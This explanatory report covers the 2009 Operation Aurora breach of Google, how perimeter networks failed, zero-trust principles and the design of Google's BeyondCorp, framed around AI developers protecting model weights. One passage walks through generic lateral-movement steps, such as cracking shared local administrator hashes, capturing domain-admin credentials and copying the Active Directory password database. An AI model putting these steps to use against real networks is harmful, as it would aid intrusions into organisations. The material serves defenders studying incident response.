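# Operation Aurora, Google's zero-trust redesign, and whether AI developers should rebuild or harden their networks

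## How did companies protect their internal networks before 2010?

In 2009, attackers linked to China broke into Google and dozens of other companies in a campaign called Operation Aurora. Google disclosed its own breach in January 2010, then spent several years changing how its employees reach internal applications. The system it built, BeyondCorp, checks every request and gives nobody access merely for being on the company network. Security engineers call designs like this zero trust.

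An AI developer that fears intruders are already inside its network may have to choose between two responses. It can clean and strengthen its existing environment while people go on working there (hardening in place), or it can set up fresh machines, accounts, keys and networks apart from the old ones (a new environment). Google kept its central login system and moved its staff to BeyondCorp gradually while the company kept working, so its response was not a rebuild. This section describes the kind of network that Google's redesign replaced, to show what the redesign changed.

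### A corporate network in 2009

Before 2010, most companies relied on perimeter security, defending a network at its edge and trusting most of what was already inside. The main tool was the firewall, a device or program that lets some traffic pass between two networks and blocks the rest. The intranet sat behind the firewall and consisted of the company's private websites and applications, such as the staff directory, expenses system and bug tracker. Employees in the office could open these directly because their computers were on the company's network.

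Employees at home or in a hotel connected through a virtual private network, or VPN. Software on the laptop builds an encrypted tunnel across the internet to a gateway at the edge of the company's network, and the laptop then works much as if it were in the building. In June 2009, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in its *Guide to Enterprise Telework and Remote Access Security* that a remote worker with an open tunnel could reach many of the organisation's computing resources. NIST also told organisations to assume that thieves would get hold of some laptops and malware would infect others, and it warned that an infected laptop could spread its malware through the company once it joined the internal network.

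NIST's *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy*, published in September 2009, pointed out that an attack from one internal machine on another often never passes through a network firewall. For that reason, some designers had begun to put firewalls inside the network too, for instance around accounting or personnel systems. A VPN gateway could also limit each user to certain resources, and some gateways checked a laptop's software updates before letting it connect. Well-run companies had such controls by 2009, but they had added them to a design that trusted internal machines by default. That default was still common in 2014, when *BeyondCorp* (Ward, 2014), Google's first paper on its new system, reported that virtually every company enforced perimeter security with firewalls, and that an attacker who got past them had relatively easy access to the intranet.

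### Where one stolen login leads

Suppose an employee in a hotel opens a malicious web page on a company laptop. The page installs malware through a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw for which the software's maker has not yet issued a fix, so even a fully updated laptop is exposed. The malware records the employee's VPN password, which gives the intruder a credential. A credential is anything a person or program presents to prove its identity, such as a password, a digital certificate or a hardware token.

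The following example shows lateral movement, in which an intruder moves from the first compromised machine to others on the network. The example is invented, but it uses real techniques. Stamos (2010) described most of them in *"Aurora" Response Recommendations*, after the security firm iSEC Partners investigated several victims of the 2009 intrusions.

1. The intruder connects through the VPN as the employee. The firewall has now done all it is going to do, since the traffic looks like a member of staff at work.
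2. The intruder reads the company's directory. Most corporate Windows networks run on Active Directory, Microsoft's central database of accounts, computers and groups. By default any ordinary user can read much of it, so the intruder soon has a map of the network and a list of its administrators.
3. The laptop holds a local administrator account. IT departments commonly set up their machines from one master copy, with the same local administrator password on all of them. Windows stores a scrambled form of that password (a hash), which the intruder can crack or, in some cases, simply present in place of the password. Either way, every machine built from the same copy is open.
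4. On one of those machines the intruder leaves software that waits for a senior administrator to log in. The wait may be short, because many companies ran automated tools that logged in to every computer with a top-level account to check its updates. The software captures the hash of that account.
5. With the administrator's password the intruder copies the whole password database from a domain controller, one of the servers that run Active Directory, and cracks it at leisure elsewhere.

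By the last step, resetting the employee's password and taking the laptop out of use won't keep the intruder out, because the intruder can log in as someone else or through a VPN account created for an invented user.

The fourth step is decisive because of the power domain administrators have. A domain is a group of computers and accounts that Active Directory manages together. Microsoft's reference guide *Appendix B* describes domain administrators as "all-powerful within their domains". By default they are also local administrators on every computer that has joined the domain, so one account can read files, install software and create users on all of them. File permissions offer little protection, because an administrator who is denied access to a file can take ownership of it and change its permissions. Microsoft therefore advises companies not to use these accounts for daily work, and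 suggests that little can be done to restrict a determined person who has one.

A domain administrator can get into nearly everything, but does not automatically have access to a server outside the domain with its own accounts. The people who run that server, however, usually work on computers inside the domain, where an intruder can watch what they type.

Intruders at a software company are often after its shared source-code repository, which stores the text of its programs and the history of every change. An intruder who can read the repository can look for further flaws, and one who can write to it may be able to alter the product. AI developers have a second target, their model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Weights are stored as files, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

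These problems persisted after 2010. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has a "red team", staff who attack an organisation with its consent to find its weaknesses. In an exercise that CISA (2023) described, the team sent deceptive emails to staff of a large organisation with sites across the United States and gained control of two workstations. It used Active Directory data and more emails to take over a third. It then moved to a misconfigured server, to the domain controller and, with forged credentials, to machines at several sites, even though the organisation had divided its network both logically and geographically. The exercise shows that dividing a network offers little protection if a single directory controls access to every part, though one exercise by skilled attackers cannot show how often such attempts succeed.

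Evicting an intruder is hard because it also requires removing every foothold, meaning any way the intruder could return, such as malware, a stolen credential or altered code. After the fifth step above, each account in the company is a possible foothold. According to the 2024 government guide *Detecting and Mitigating AD Compromises*, sophisticated intruders may stay inside Active Directory for months or even years, and evicting the most determined can require anything from resetting every user's password to rebuilding Active Directory itself.

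### Doubts about the perimeter

A group of chief information security officers from several countries concluded before Google did that the perimeter was failing. In the early 2000s they founded the Jericho Forum, named after the city whose walls fell down, and they called their alternative "de-perimeterisation". Network Computing's *Jericho Trumpets At Identity's Walls* (2011) recounted that they were struggling to make IT both more collaborative and more secure, two demands that seemed opposed. Partners, contractors and customers needed access, and each new opening made the perimeter less effective.

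Spencer and Pizio (2023), in *The de-perimeterisation of information security*, identify one source of the idea as a cash canister that stains the banknotes with ink when a thief forces it, so the protection travels with the money and does not depend on the vault. The Jericho Forum expressed the same thought in the first of its published "commandments", which is that protection should be specific and appropriate to the asset at risk. When iTnews reported on the Forum's first white paper in *Jericho finally sets out vision of open networks*, the Forum's chair was David Lacey, head of information security at Britain's Royal Mail. The Forum did not ask anyone to remove their firewalls, and it allowed that firewalls at the boundary might remain useful.

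John Kindervag, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester, gave this approach its lasting name, "zero trust". *No More Chewy Centers*, published in September 2010, starts from an old saying in the trade that a network should be like an M&M, hard on the outside and soft in the middle (Kindervag, 2010). Firewalls came with one port labelled "trusted" and another labelled "untrusted", and Kindervag argued that nobody could tell any longer which cable belonged in which. Kindervag proposed treating all traffic as untrusted. Companies would secure access to every resource wherever the request came from, give each user the least access the job required, and inspect and log internal traffic as well as external.

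Although the report appeared eight months after Google's disclosure, its main example was an insider. Philip Cummings worked on the help desk of a firm that supplied software to credit bureaus, and so had their clients' passwords. A criminal group offered $60 for each credit report. Cummings left the firm in 2000, but a laptop he had programmed kept downloading reports for the group until 2002, by which time the thieves had stolen about 30,000 identities and at least $2.7 million. Ford's credit company, a customer of the credit bureaus, noticed the thefts, but the bureaus never did. The crime differs from espionage by a foreign state, but as in the laptop example, a valid credential kept working long after anyone had a reason to accept it.

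Kindervag credited the Jericho Forum in an endnote, and a decade later NIST also traced zero trust back to the Forum. Before anyone used the term "zero trust", the US Defense Department had also published a plan, called "black core", for securing individual transactions instead of the perimeter.

### The official definition

The standard reference is now NIST's Special Publication 800-207, by Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*. They define zero trust as a collection of concepts for making accurate decisions about access, request by request and with the least privilege needed, on a network that one regards as already compromised. A zero trust architecture is an organisation's plan for putting those concepts to work. Seven tenets fill out the definition, which in shortened form are:

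1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource to protect.
2. All communication gets the same protection, whether it starts inside or outside the organisation's network.
3. The organisation grants access to one resource at a time, for one session.
4. The decision follows a policy that weighs the user's identity, the state of the device and, where useful, things like behaviour, time and location.
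5. The organisation monitors the security of all its devices and trusts none of them inherently.
6. Checks on identity and permission come before access, and may recur during a session.
7. The organisation collects data on its devices, traffic and access requests, and uses it to improve the policy.

Rose and colleagues call these tenets an ideal that few organisations will meet in full. The wording is also somewhat loose, since the definition covers each request, while the third tenet covers each session and permits a check made only "sometime recently".

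They compare perimeter security to an airport, with the whole company network as the departure hall. Passengers pass one security checkpoint and then mingle freely at the gates, where everyone is trusted to the level of that check. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each resource, which shrinks the area of unexamined trust behind it.

The tenets would not protect the hotel laptop from the malicious web page. Malware on an employee's machine, using that employee's login, may well pass the checks until monitoring detects it. The intruder would then get roughly the access the employee was allowed, but moving to other machines would be much harder. Rose and colleagues list stolen credentials among the remaining threats, along with subversion of the system that makes access decisions, which would allow an intruder to let anyone in.

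They also advise organisations to introduce zero trust step by step, and say that a wholesale replacement of technology will not achieve it. They expect most organisations to run a mixture of old and new for a long time. This advice is meant for an organisation planning an upgrade, and one that is trying to evict a known intruder has other priorities.

Newer official documents build on the 2020 definition without replacing it. In its *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) lists SP 800-207 as a foundational document, summarises the approach as "never trust, always verify" and "assume breach", and describes zero trust as an addition to perimeter defences. The guidelines are for the US military, its contractors and other operators of national security systems. The military's zero-trust strategy contains 152 activities, and an organisation must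 complete 91 of them to reach the "target" level. In May, NSA (2026) put the guidelines on an interactive web page, where it plans to add the later phases.

### A principle and the products sold under its name

Rose and colleagues state that zero trust is a set of guiding principles and that no single architecture defines it. Kindervag (2010) had made a similar point in the second Forrester report, *Build Security Into Your Network's DNA*, telling readers that they could not simply buy a zero trust network. But in the same report he proposed a new class of device, a "segmentation gateway" at the centre of the network through which all traffic would pass, and named five vendors whose products were nearly ready to serve as one.

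That design has little in common with Google's beyond the principle. Kindervag wanted to divide the network and inspect the traffic crossing it, and he held that identity in computer systems is "ultimately unknowable". BeyondCorp, as Google (2019) describes it, grants access based on what the company knows about the user and the device. Two companies can therefore both truthfully say they have adopted zero trust even if they have almost no equipment in common.

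Vendors took advantage of this latitude. Forrester itself later complained, in its blurb for *The Definition of Modern Zero Trust*, that marketing hype had co-opted the term and left buyers sceptical. Products can help, and there are many ways to combine them. For a 2025 practice guide, NIST and 24 collaborators assembled 19 example architectures from commercial technology. But a company can install any of these products and still have the same local administrator password on every laptop, and update tools that log in everywhere as a domain administrator. The intruder from the hotel would then need only one machine where that password still works.

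## What did the intruders do inside Google, and how were they removed?

Google has said little publicly about what the intruders did inside its network. Its own account consists mostly of a short statement from January 2010, and a speech and a documentary series from 2022. Journalists supplied most of the details, often from anonymous sources. The journalists' accounts agree on the main sequence of events but differ on some points that matter for how the intruders were removed, above all how long they had been inside.

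### From a chat message to the login code

*Cyberattack on Google Said to Hit Password System* (Markoff, 2010), a New York Times report, gives the fullest description of the intruders' route. It relies mainly on one person with direct knowledge of Google's internal inquiry. According to that person, the theft began with an instant message to a Google employee in China, who clicked on a link in it. A later version of the report, in the Deccan Herald, adds that the employee was using Microsoft's Messenger program.

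The journalist Nicole Perlroth interviewed members of Google's security team for her 2021 book *This Is How They Tell Me the World Ends*. In an excerpt published by Literary Hub, she writes that several employees in the Beijing office clicked on the link, which came with the words "Go Kill Yourself". If she is right, the investigators had to find several machines that were compromised at the start, and missing one would have left the intruders a way back.

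The link led to a website hosted in Taiwan. What happened next is fairly certain, because security companies obtained the malware and analyzed it. According to McAfee's *More Details on "Operation Aurora"* (2010), the page contained JavaScript that exploited a zero-day vulnerability in Internet Explorer. Browsers run JavaScript code automatically, so the employee had to do nothing beyond following the link. The flaw let the page run a program of the intruders' choosing, which installed a remote access Trojan, malware that gives a distant operator control of a machine. The Trojan started whenever the computer did and contacted the intruders' server, after which they could view, create and change information on the computer.

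McAfee also pointed out that Data Execution Prevention, a Windows safeguard that stops code from running in memory meant for data, would have blocked the only version of the attack then known. Internet Explorer 8 used it by default, and version 7 offered it as an option. A newer browser might therefore have stopped this page, though a group with one unpublished flaw may well have had others.

The intruders used the employee's computer to reach the computers of a group of software developers at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. These developers worked on Gaia, the system that checked passwords for almost all of Google's web services. Gaia let Google's employees and customers sign in once and then use email, business applications and other services. Google had described it in public only once, at a technical conference four years earlier.

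The intruders seemed to know the names of Gaia's developers. They had access to Moma, an internal directory that described each Google employee's work in detail, and Markoff reported that they may have used it to find those developers. Employees use a staff directory to look each other up, so a search for the login team would probably have looked like ordinary work.

The intruders first targeted the developers' work computers, then used what Markoff calls "a set of sophisticated techniques" to get into the repositories that held Gaia's source code. They eventually controlled a repository the team used, and they copied the code to computers at Rackspace, a Texas web-hosting company, without the company's knowledge. Traffic from Google to an American hosting company presumably attracted less attention than traffic to China would have. Nobody has said publicly where the code went from there.

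Markoff's source described all this as a raid that took less than two days in December 2009. The Washington Post article *Chinese hackers who breached Google gained access to sensitive data* (Nakashima, 2013), which cites several former government officials for the discovery of the breach, said the hackers had been inside Google's servers for at least a year. Both accounts can be true if the theft of Gaia was the last and quickest part of a longer intrusion, but in that case the intruders did not first get in through the instant message.

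The public evidence doesn't settle which period is right, but there is some reason to take the longer one seriously. Markoff reported that investigators at another well-known Silicon Valley company found signs of intrusions going back more than two years. According to Perlroth, Google had only just installed the alarms that caught the intruders, so it could easily have missed an earlier intrusion. But the officials may not have been well placed to know. Google and the FBI argued for months over whether the bureau could see the technical logs, and Google refused access to an FBI agent who came to Mountain View to investigate.

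### The pattern at other victims

Other companies had similar experiences. In February 2010 Stamos described a seven-step pattern that iSEC Partners had seen across the victims it worked with. The techniques in the previous section's invented hotel example come from the middle steps. The table compares the whole pattern with what is publicly known about Google.

| Step in iSEC's pattern | Google |
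| --- | --- |
| 1. Trick someone, often in an overseas office, into visiting a malicious website | Instant message to one or more employees in China |
| 2. Use a browser flaw to install malware | Zero-day vulnerability in Internet Explorer |
| 3. Have the malware call a control server | Yes, judging by the malware that security companies analysed |
| 4. Gain more power on the Windows network with stored or local administrator credentials | Not public |
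| 5. Try to copy the password database from Active Directory | Not public |
| 6. Get VPN access with cracked credentials or an invented user | Not public |
| 7. Go after whatever the victim has that is worth taking | Gaia's source code, and possibly a database of surveillance orders |

The three gaps all fall between the first computer in China and the developers' computers in California. Stamos did not name iSEC's clients, so the pattern cannot fill them in. The gaps matter because lateral movement is the part of an attack that network design can do most to prevent. The closest thing to an official explanation is a speech by Google's president of global affairs, Walker (2022), who said that Google had been building high walls and that attackers who got past them had "wide internal access". This matches the previous section's description of perimeter security, but Walker did not say which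 credentials or connections the intruders used.

Stamos thought none of the techniques was especially new, but the attackers' skill and patience went well beyond what most companies could handle. Every victim that iSEC worked with already had antivirus software across the company, but it didn't stop the first infection or the steps that followed at any of them. At many victims, a large share of the infected machines were in overseas offices, where attackers approached staff through social networks and chat. Monitoring DNS queries, the lookups by which a computer turns a name into an internet address, worked best for tracking the attackers. The malware used these lookups to find its control server, and the attackers liked to use services that let them change the address quickly, so they could move the server before investigators got to it.

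Stamos advised companies to harden their existing networks by requiring smart cards for domain administrators, ending the sharing of local passwords, collecting logs in one place and limiting what overseas offices could reach. But he wrote this for companies that had found no sign of the intruders. He told known victims to contact iSEC for a more aggressive plan, which he did not publish.

### How well companies guarded their source code

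In March 2010 McAfee, which had analysed the malware from Google and other victims, released a report on how the attackers got at source code. McAfee's chief technology officer, George Kurtz, presented the findings at the RSA security conference. He said that many companies guarded their financial systems closely but left their repositories "broadly accessible" to anyone already inside, according to CRN's *RSA: Aurora Hackers Targeted Google Source Code*.

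McAfee's researchers then examined Perforce, the repository software that Google and many other companies used. According to CIO Australia, they found that it sent passwords across the network unencrypted and let anonymous users create accounts. It also ran with more privileges than it needed, which gave an attacker another way into the machine it ran on. Kurtz added that most companies kept few logs of activity in their repositories. Perforce (2010) answered that hackers seeking intellectual property would naturally look where companies keep it.

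According to CRN, Kurtz said that bugs in Perforce had made the theft easy. Stamos disagreed, telling CIO Australia that the attackers didn't need to break into any repository because they controlled the computers of engineers who already had access. Markoff's description of Google fits Stamos's account better, since the intruders went to the developers' machines first, although the phrase "sophisticated techniques" could also include exploiting a software flaw.

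If flaws in Perforce were to blame, a company could become much safer by fixing them. But if the intruders simply used the engineers' own access, those fixes would have changed little, and the company would have to reduce what each engineer can reach. Stamos was most troubled by how much data the attackers had got from a small number of machines, and said that most engineers "have access to way more than they need". At Google, 8,000 engineers had access to a Perforce server with about 600 gigabytes of data, though it is not clear whether all of them could read Gaia's code. The intruders' effort to find the Gaia team suggests that perhaps not all of them could, or that the intruders also wanted something else on those developers' computers.

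### What the intruders took

Google confirmed only part of the loss. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010), posted on 12 January by its chief legal officer David Drummond, said the attack had "resulted in the theft of intellectual property" but did not say what was stolen. When Markoff's article named Gaia three months later, Google's executives declined to comment on the new details. Google had also briefed the Senate Intelligence Committee in a classified session in March, but a person familiar with that testimony said the company did not describe the stolen software.

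The report that the intruders took Gaia's code comes from a single anonymous source, who knew the investigation and gave a detailed account. That account closely fits what Google later told a US government board about the group's interests (described below). The theft is therefore very likely, though Google has not publicly confirmed it.

In its January statement, Google said it had evidence that a primary goal of the attackers was to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, and that it believed they had failed. They appeared to have reached only two accounts, where they saw subject lines and information such as the date the account was created, but not the content of any message. Google also reported that outsiders had routinely read the mail of dozens of other people who campaigned for human rights in China. It treated this as separate because those outsiders had most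 likely used phishing or malware on the users' own computers and had not broken into Google. Markoff wrote that the intruders did not appear to have stolen any Gmail users' passwords.

The third reported loss became public only in 2013. Current and former officials told Nakashima that Google's technicians discovered during the response that the intruders had also got into a database of court orders that let US agencies monitor suspects' email. It held years of information on thousands of orders, the most sensitive of which came from the secret court that approves the surveillance of foreign spies and other foreign targets. A government that could read the database might learn which of its agents the FBI was watching, and could then warn them or feed the FBI false information.

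Google told the FBI about this breach but not the public. Google and the FBI both declined to comment on the article. It is unclear how much the intruders learned. The FBI assessed the damage extensively, including by checking whether people under surveillance had switched to other ways of communicating, and found no damage to national security.

This part of the story is plausible but less well supported than the rest. All the officials who described the database were anonymous. David Aucsmith, a senior director at Microsoft, had told a conference that attackers looked for Microsoft accounts that were under wiretap orders, which gave the article some support. But Microsoft then disputed that the campaign had compromised its servers, and Aucsmith said his remarks did not refer to any specific Microsoft findings. The article also wrongly states that Drummond admitted in his post that the source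 code for Google's search engine had been stolen.

### Why stolen login code stays useful

A company can make a stolen password useless by resetting it, but it can't do the same with stolen source code. Nearly all of Google's services depended on the login system, so Google could not replace it overnight. The intruders could learn about the live system from their copy of its code for as long as the two remained similar.

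The intruders would have been looking for mistakes in the source code. Code shows which inputs a program checks and which it doesn't, so a skilled reader can find flaws that would take an outsider much longer to discover by trial and error. Experts who spoke to Markoff thought the intruders might find weaknesses that Google's own engineers had missed. Kurtz pointed to an even quicker method, which was to find "the pot of gold at the end of the rainbow", his term for the reports of unfixed bugs that a company's development systems may hold.

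Stealing the code did not by itself give the intruders access to anyone's account. Login systems rely on secret keys, which are meant to keep accounts safe even from someone who has read the code. When a user signs in, the service gives the browser a login cookie, a small piece of data that proves the user has already entered the password. The service protects this cookie with a cryptographic key. An intruder who had that key and knew from the code how to build a cookie could in principle produce a valid one for any account without knowing its password.

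There is evidence that the group behind Aurora was interested in this. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government officials and industry experts, profiled the group in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), drawing on a meeting with Google. The Board reported that the group tried to find out where the source code for account logins was, which engineers worked on it, how organisations deployed their login systems, and where and how they managed the keys for login cookies. The Board does not say which of these the group looked for at Google in 2009 and which elsewhere. But the first two match Markoff's account of the search for Gaia's developers, and an intruder who knew all four would have most of the information needed to forge a login. The Board links the same group to the 2023 theft of US officials' email from Microsoft, in which the intruders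 forged login tokens with a stolen key.

People also feared that the intruders might have used their control of a code repository to insert a back door into Gaia, which would have given them a hidden way past the password check. Google would then have installed the back door in its own data centres around the world, and resetting passwords would not have closed it. The specialists Markoff consulted thought this would have been remarkably difficult, especially once Google's security staff knew about the theft. Neither Markoff's report nor Google's statement says that it happened.

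Google's engineers could look for tampering by reading the changes made while the intruders were inside, since a repository records every change along with its author and date. However, a change that an intruder makes through a developer's account carries the developer's name, so reviewers also have to check changes that appear to come from colleagues. Engineers can manage to read two days of changes to a login system, but a year of changes is a far bigger job. Google has not said publicly what it reviewed.

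### How many victims, and who was responsible

Google said in January that the attackers had targeted at least 20 other large companies, in industries including finance, technology, media and chemicals. Stamos wrote in February that Google had notified more than 30 companies, and that later investigations suggested more than a hundred possible targets. In March, according to eWeek, Kurtz believed that the hackers had broken into at least 30 companies and perhaps as many as 100. In April, Markoff gave the figure as "more than two dozen".

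These numbers don't all measure the same thing. An attacker can target a company without getting in, and Google could notify only the companies it knew about. It was also unclear which attacks belonged to the campaign. Stamos warned that it was hard to tell how closely the people behind the hundred or so cases were related to Google's attackers, and investigators told Markoff that the software used in the break-ins differed significantly from one company to another. Most victims never came forward, so outsiders couldn't check the total. "At least 20 others" is the safest figure, though the higher ones may well be right.

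Sophos explained that the name Aurora came from file paths analysts found in the malware, where its authors' programming tools had left them.

In January 2010 Google said that the attack originated in China, but it did not accuse the Chinese government. Helft and Markoff (2010), in *In Rebuke of China, Focus Falls on Cybersecurity*, reported two days later that it was still unclear who was responsible. The technical clues then available were suggestive at best:

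- Investigators traced the attacks to computers at two Chinese campuses, but acknowledged that the intruders might have routed their traffic through them to hide its true origin.
- The malware contained an unusual method of checking data for errors. According to Cybereason's *Malicious Life Podcast*, almost every mention of that method online came from a Chinese source.
- The security firm HBGary concluded that the malware's developers very probably worked in Chinese, and that they had designed its control system for Chinese users. Help Net Security's *Operation Aurora malware investigated* noted that there was still no hard evidence against the Chinese state.

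All of this points to people who knew Chinese, but it is weak evidence of who employed them. The choice of targets is stronger evidence, because criminals would have had little use for Chinese dissidents' email, and a list of people under US surveillance would be most valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

The case for Chinese state involvement later became stronger, though mostly on evidence that outsiders cannot inspect. Perlroth writes in the Literary Hub excerpt that investigators came to recognise the attackers as a group that Mandiant, the security firm Google had called in, had encountered before. By her account, the group worked on contract for the Chinese government, and the US National Security Agency tracked it as Legion Yankee. She also writes that China's Ministry of State Security hired freelance hackers at universities and internet companies, partly so that the government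 could deny involvement. That would explain how an attack traced to a campus could still serve the state. Walker said in 2022 that Aurora was "attributed to the Chinese government", without saying by whom. In 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board reported that Google had linked the group behind Aurora to at least one entity tied to the 2023 intruders, whom several sources had connected to the Chinese state. That link does not prove that the two groups are the same.

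The targets, the group's later record and the judgement of investigators who saw the logs all fit a Chinese state operation, and no other explanation in the public accounts fits them nearly as well. China has consistently denied hacking US computer systems, and an embassy spokesman told Nakashima in 2013 that nobody had produced hard evidence.

In its January statement, Google also said it would stop censoring results on Google.cn, its search site for mainland China, even if this meant closing the site. In March it said it would redirect searches from the mainland to its Hong Kong site.

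### Detection and the emergency response

Google's newly installed alarms went off constantly in December 2009, usually because an employee had done something harmless. On a Monday in the middle of that month, an intern on the security team spent several hours investigating one. By about four in the afternoon, the intruder was moving rapidly in and out of employees' computers. Heather Adkins, who ran the team, told Perlroth it was the fastest attack they had ever seen. Over dinner that evening, the engineers still wondered whether the intruder was an insider looking for salary records.

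Android Authority's *Here are the craziest stories from the new Hacking Google documentary* (2022), which summarises Google's film about the attack, gives the date as 14 December. Engineers in Zurich followed the intruder overnight in California, and by ten on Tuesday morning the whole security team knew about the attack. The intruder's activity then stopped, and resumed in the evening. Four in the afternoon in California is eight the next morning in Beijing, so these hours fit a working day in China or elsewhere in much of East Asia.

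By Perlroth's chronology, Google called Mandiant, a Virginia firm that investigates break-ins, on Wednesday, and its team arrived the next day. The intruder was still collecting data and code. Google had therefore watched a live intrusion for about three days before the outside specialists began, and it may have lost more code in that time. It is unclear from the accounts whether Google left the intruder connected on purpose. There can be good reasons to do so. In Google's *The One With Heather Adkins*, recorded in 2025, Adkins recommends getting a complete picture of an attack before cutting everything off.

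Mandiant's investigators asked for firewall logs, web logs, emails and chats. Google's own staff asked employees around the world why their computers had opened particular files, and by the end of the day they had ruled out an insider. The investigators followed the infection from machine to machine until they noticed that several employees in Beijing had been using the same outside chat service, and they found the link in those chats. Google was able to learn how the intruders had got in only because it still had records of the conversations, and by then several days had passed since it first noticed them.

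The effort soon outgrew three conference rooms and moved into an empty building, where some 250 employees worked on it. Google hired security engineers from its competitors and from intelligence agencies, and offered signing bonuses of $100,000. Employees cancelled their holiday trips and could not tell their families why. Few companies could respond on this scale, and Stamos wrote that even most of the Fortune 500 could not assemble a team with the range of skills such an incident requires.

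According to Android Authority's summary of the film, Google finally removed the intruders by taking every employee off the network and resetting all passwords. Because the passwords were all reset together, the intruders had no other stolen password to use. Security staff had already pulled hard drives from computers across the campus to examine them. The summary omits the date and how long employees stayed disconnected. Its details need some caution, because it is a light article about a film Google made about itself, and it mistakes Operation Aurora for the name of a Google project.

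But any malware still on an employee's computer could have recorded the new password too, so the reset could work only if Google had cleaned or replaced every infected machine. Less is public about this cleanup than about any other part of the response. Google has not said how many computers the intruders compromised, how many it wiped or how many it replaced. It also has not said whether it changed the keys that protect login cookies, or how it concluded that the intruders were gone.

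The removal of the hard drives shows that some employees must have received new drives or computers, but not how many. Google's *Meet the hackers keeping you safe online*, a post that accompanied the film, lists "new hardware" among the results of "a complete overhaul of our security team, strategy and technical capabilities". The post also mentions billions of dollars of investment, but it doesn't say how much of the hardware was new or when Google got it. The hardware could just as well be security equipment that Google bought or designed years later. The public evidence therefore doesn't support citing Google as a company that threw out its compromised computers and started again.

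Google kept at least one major system, Gaia, whose code the intruders had copied. In April 2010 employees and customers were still signing in through it, by then under the name Single Sign-On. Google had tightened the security of its data centres and of the connections between its services and users' computers. Within hours of the January announcement, it had also said it would add a layer of encryption to Gmail.

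## How does BeyondCorp decide who may use an application, and how did Google adopt it?

BeyondCorp decides whether to allow each request based on who is asking and which computer the request comes from. Google began the project in 2010 or 2011 and was still moving staff to it in 2017. Its engineers described the design and the move in six papers published between December 2014 and 2018.

### Did Aurora cause the redesign?

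BeyondCorp is often described as Google's response to Aurora. According to the website *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, which promotes the model to other companies, Google began to rethink its security when the attack happened.

The best evidence linking BeyondCorp to Aurora comes from people at Google, writing about ten years later. *Recovery and Aftermath*, a chapter by Perry, O'Connor and colleagues in Google's 2020 book on secure systems, lists BeyondCorp among the changes Google set out to make after the attack. According to the chapter, Google made some changes overnight, while BeyondCorp and the spread of security keys took longer. Heather Adkins, who co-wrote the chapter, ran Google's security team during the attack and was well placed to know. But the passage is only two sentences long and leaves out who decided to build BeyondCorp, and when.

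The first BeyondCorp paper does not mention Aurora, but Ward may well be alluding to the attack in remarking that most companies consider the internal network a safe place for their applications, and that Google's experience had proved them wrong. The paper's stated reasons are mostly about how people work. A perimeter worked when all the staff sat in the company's buildings, but by 2014 they travelled, used many kinds of device and relied on cloud services hosted elsewhere.

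Google's blog posts give similar reasons. *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN*, from 2017, dates the project to 2010 and presents it as a new way to give employees secure remote access. In 2019 Google wrote that the need for it had become clear by 2011. Employees were working from home, hotels and buses, and the VPN was a nuisance, especially on phones. Contractors in the office needed only a few of the resources that the office network opened to them. Security was another reason, because people regularly brought compromised laptops inside the perimeter. Neither post mentions Aurora, but both also advertise Google products, and customers may find getting rid of the VPN more appealing than a story about a break-in.

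Aurora was probably a major cause of BeyondCorp, but not the only one. Both starting dates fall within about two years of the attack, and the design addresses the wide internal access that Walker described. Google also had good reasons unrelated to China to get rid of its VPN, and might have built something similar a few years later anyway. This mixture of motives helps explain the pace, because a company can take years to move its last application off a VPN unless it has an intruder inside.

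### What Google records about devices and people

BeyondCorp starts with an inventory of devices. Only managed devices, which Google buys and maintains itself, may reach internal applications, so Google has to know which machines it owns and what condition each is in. The inventory merges records from many systems, such as the list of purchased equipment, the tools that install software and the scanners that look for vulnerabilities.

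*Design to Deployment at Google* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) reported that the device inventory drew on more than 15 sources and took in about three million changes a day. Software collects some of the data automatically, including the operating system version and the result of the last security scan. IT staff enter other data by hand, such as the name of a laptop's owner. According to Google, by 2019 the inventory had to cover several hundred thousand workstations, laptops and phones.

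Google identifies laptops and desktops by a device certificate, a digital document that ties a machine to a cryptographic key. The machine keeps a matching private key and can prove that it has this key without revealing it. Google issues certificates only to machines with a correct record in the inventory. If the private key is stored in a security chip, an intruder should not be able to copy it to another computer. If someone installs a certificate on a second machine anyway, the inventory software detects that the other identifiers don't match and lowers the device's trust level. Phones use an identifier from their operating system instead.

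A certificate only identifies the device making a request and does not grant access by itself. *BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016) points out that if an intruder stole the key Google uses to sign its certificates, they could produce certificates for invented laptops. The system would still not trust those laptops, because the inventory would have no record of them.

Google keeps a database of users and groups that is linked to its personnel system, so it changes when someone joins, changes jobs or leaves. Employees prove who they are through single sign-on, one login service for all internal applications. The service requires a password and a second proof of identity, then issues a token, a piece of data that stands in for the login for a short time.

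A program that Google calls the trust inferer uses the inventory's records to assign each device a trust tier, and each application requires a minimum tier. Osborn and colleagues give the example of a catering company whose delivery crew need to look up the address of a wedding but have no reason to open the billing system. To reach a high tier at Google, a laptop might need an encrypted disk, the latest security updates, management software that runs without errors, and records that agree across all the sources.

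The trust inferer recalculates a device's tier whenever the device's record changes or the device stops reporting, so an unused laptop can lose trust. Google once used this to block every device that might have had Stagefright, a flaw in Android phones, before those devices requested access.

Osborn and colleagues recommend giving each device only the tier its user needs. Requiring the highest tier for everything would be simpler, but it would inconvenience employees, because the more sensitive the data a device can open, the more often Google checks that its user is present and the sooner it requires updates.

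### The access proxy and the office network

Every request to an internal web application passes through a server called the access proxy. The proxy is on the public internet, and the applications' public addresses lead to it, so anyone online can send it a request. It encrypts the connection, collects proof of identity and queries another program, the access control engine, which decides whether to allow the request.

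The engine works through a list of rules. Some apply to the whole company, such as one that bars low-tier devices from submitting source code. Others apply to one application, and its owners write them. The proxy handles these broad decisions, while the application can make finer ones, such as whether a particular person may change a particular record.

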